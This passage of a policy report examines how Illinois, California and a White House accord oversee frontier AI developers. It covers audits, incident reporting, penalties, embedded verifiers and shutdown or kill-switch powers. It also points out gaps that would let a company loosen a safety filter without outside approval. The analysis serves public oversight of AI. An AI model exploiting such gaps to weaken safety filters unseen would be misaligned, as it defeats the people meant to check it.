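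The audit covers internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority, so it could expose a quorum that is required by policy but doesn't operate in practice. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It must also publish any material change to its framework, with reasons, within 30 days. But under these rules the public learns about a change after it is made, and moving a filter threshold may not count as a change to the framework.

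The incident-reporting rules have a similar gap. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in immediate danger, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027*. In the engrossed bill, an unauthorised modification of the weights is a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A modification ordered by the chief executive may well count as authorised, and loosening a filter doesn't change the weights.

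Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $7.6 million an hour. The larger penalty is less than half an hour of that revenue, so publicity will probably deter such a company more than the fine.

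California has regulated auditors but has not made audits compulsory. Under AB 1405, auditors must register from 2029, and nobody may lead an audit of work they were responsible for at the company in the previous 12 months. A companion law, SB 813, lets the state certify independent verifiers. Mondaq reports that Governor Newsom then brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier developers and of a government-verified "kill switch". An embedded verifier would be the first outsider able to see manifest 42 during its 24-hour wait. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's filing commits the company to embedded evaluators anyway.

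| Measure | What outsiders learn | Power to stop a change | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The auditor and board committee learn whether controls work | None for outsiders; the board committee can require repairs | Voluntary; first deadlines at the end of December |
| Illinois SB 315 | The auditor sees internal documents; the public sees a redacted report | None beforehand; fines afterwards | In force from January 2027, audits from 2028 |
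| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Who the auditors are and what they found, if a company orders an audit | None | Signed; some deadlines brought forward |

Congress may go further. Several bipartisan proposals called for compulsory audits, evaluations before release and ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November, according to Tam's *United States*. Governor Pritzker of Illinois has asked the incoming Democratic Congress for federal rules that leave state laws in place, but it is uncertain whether Trump would sign them, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. The power to shut down a system would let a government tighten restrictions, much as one keyholder can under the asymmetric rule, but it would not give anyone outside the company a say when the company wants to loosen them.
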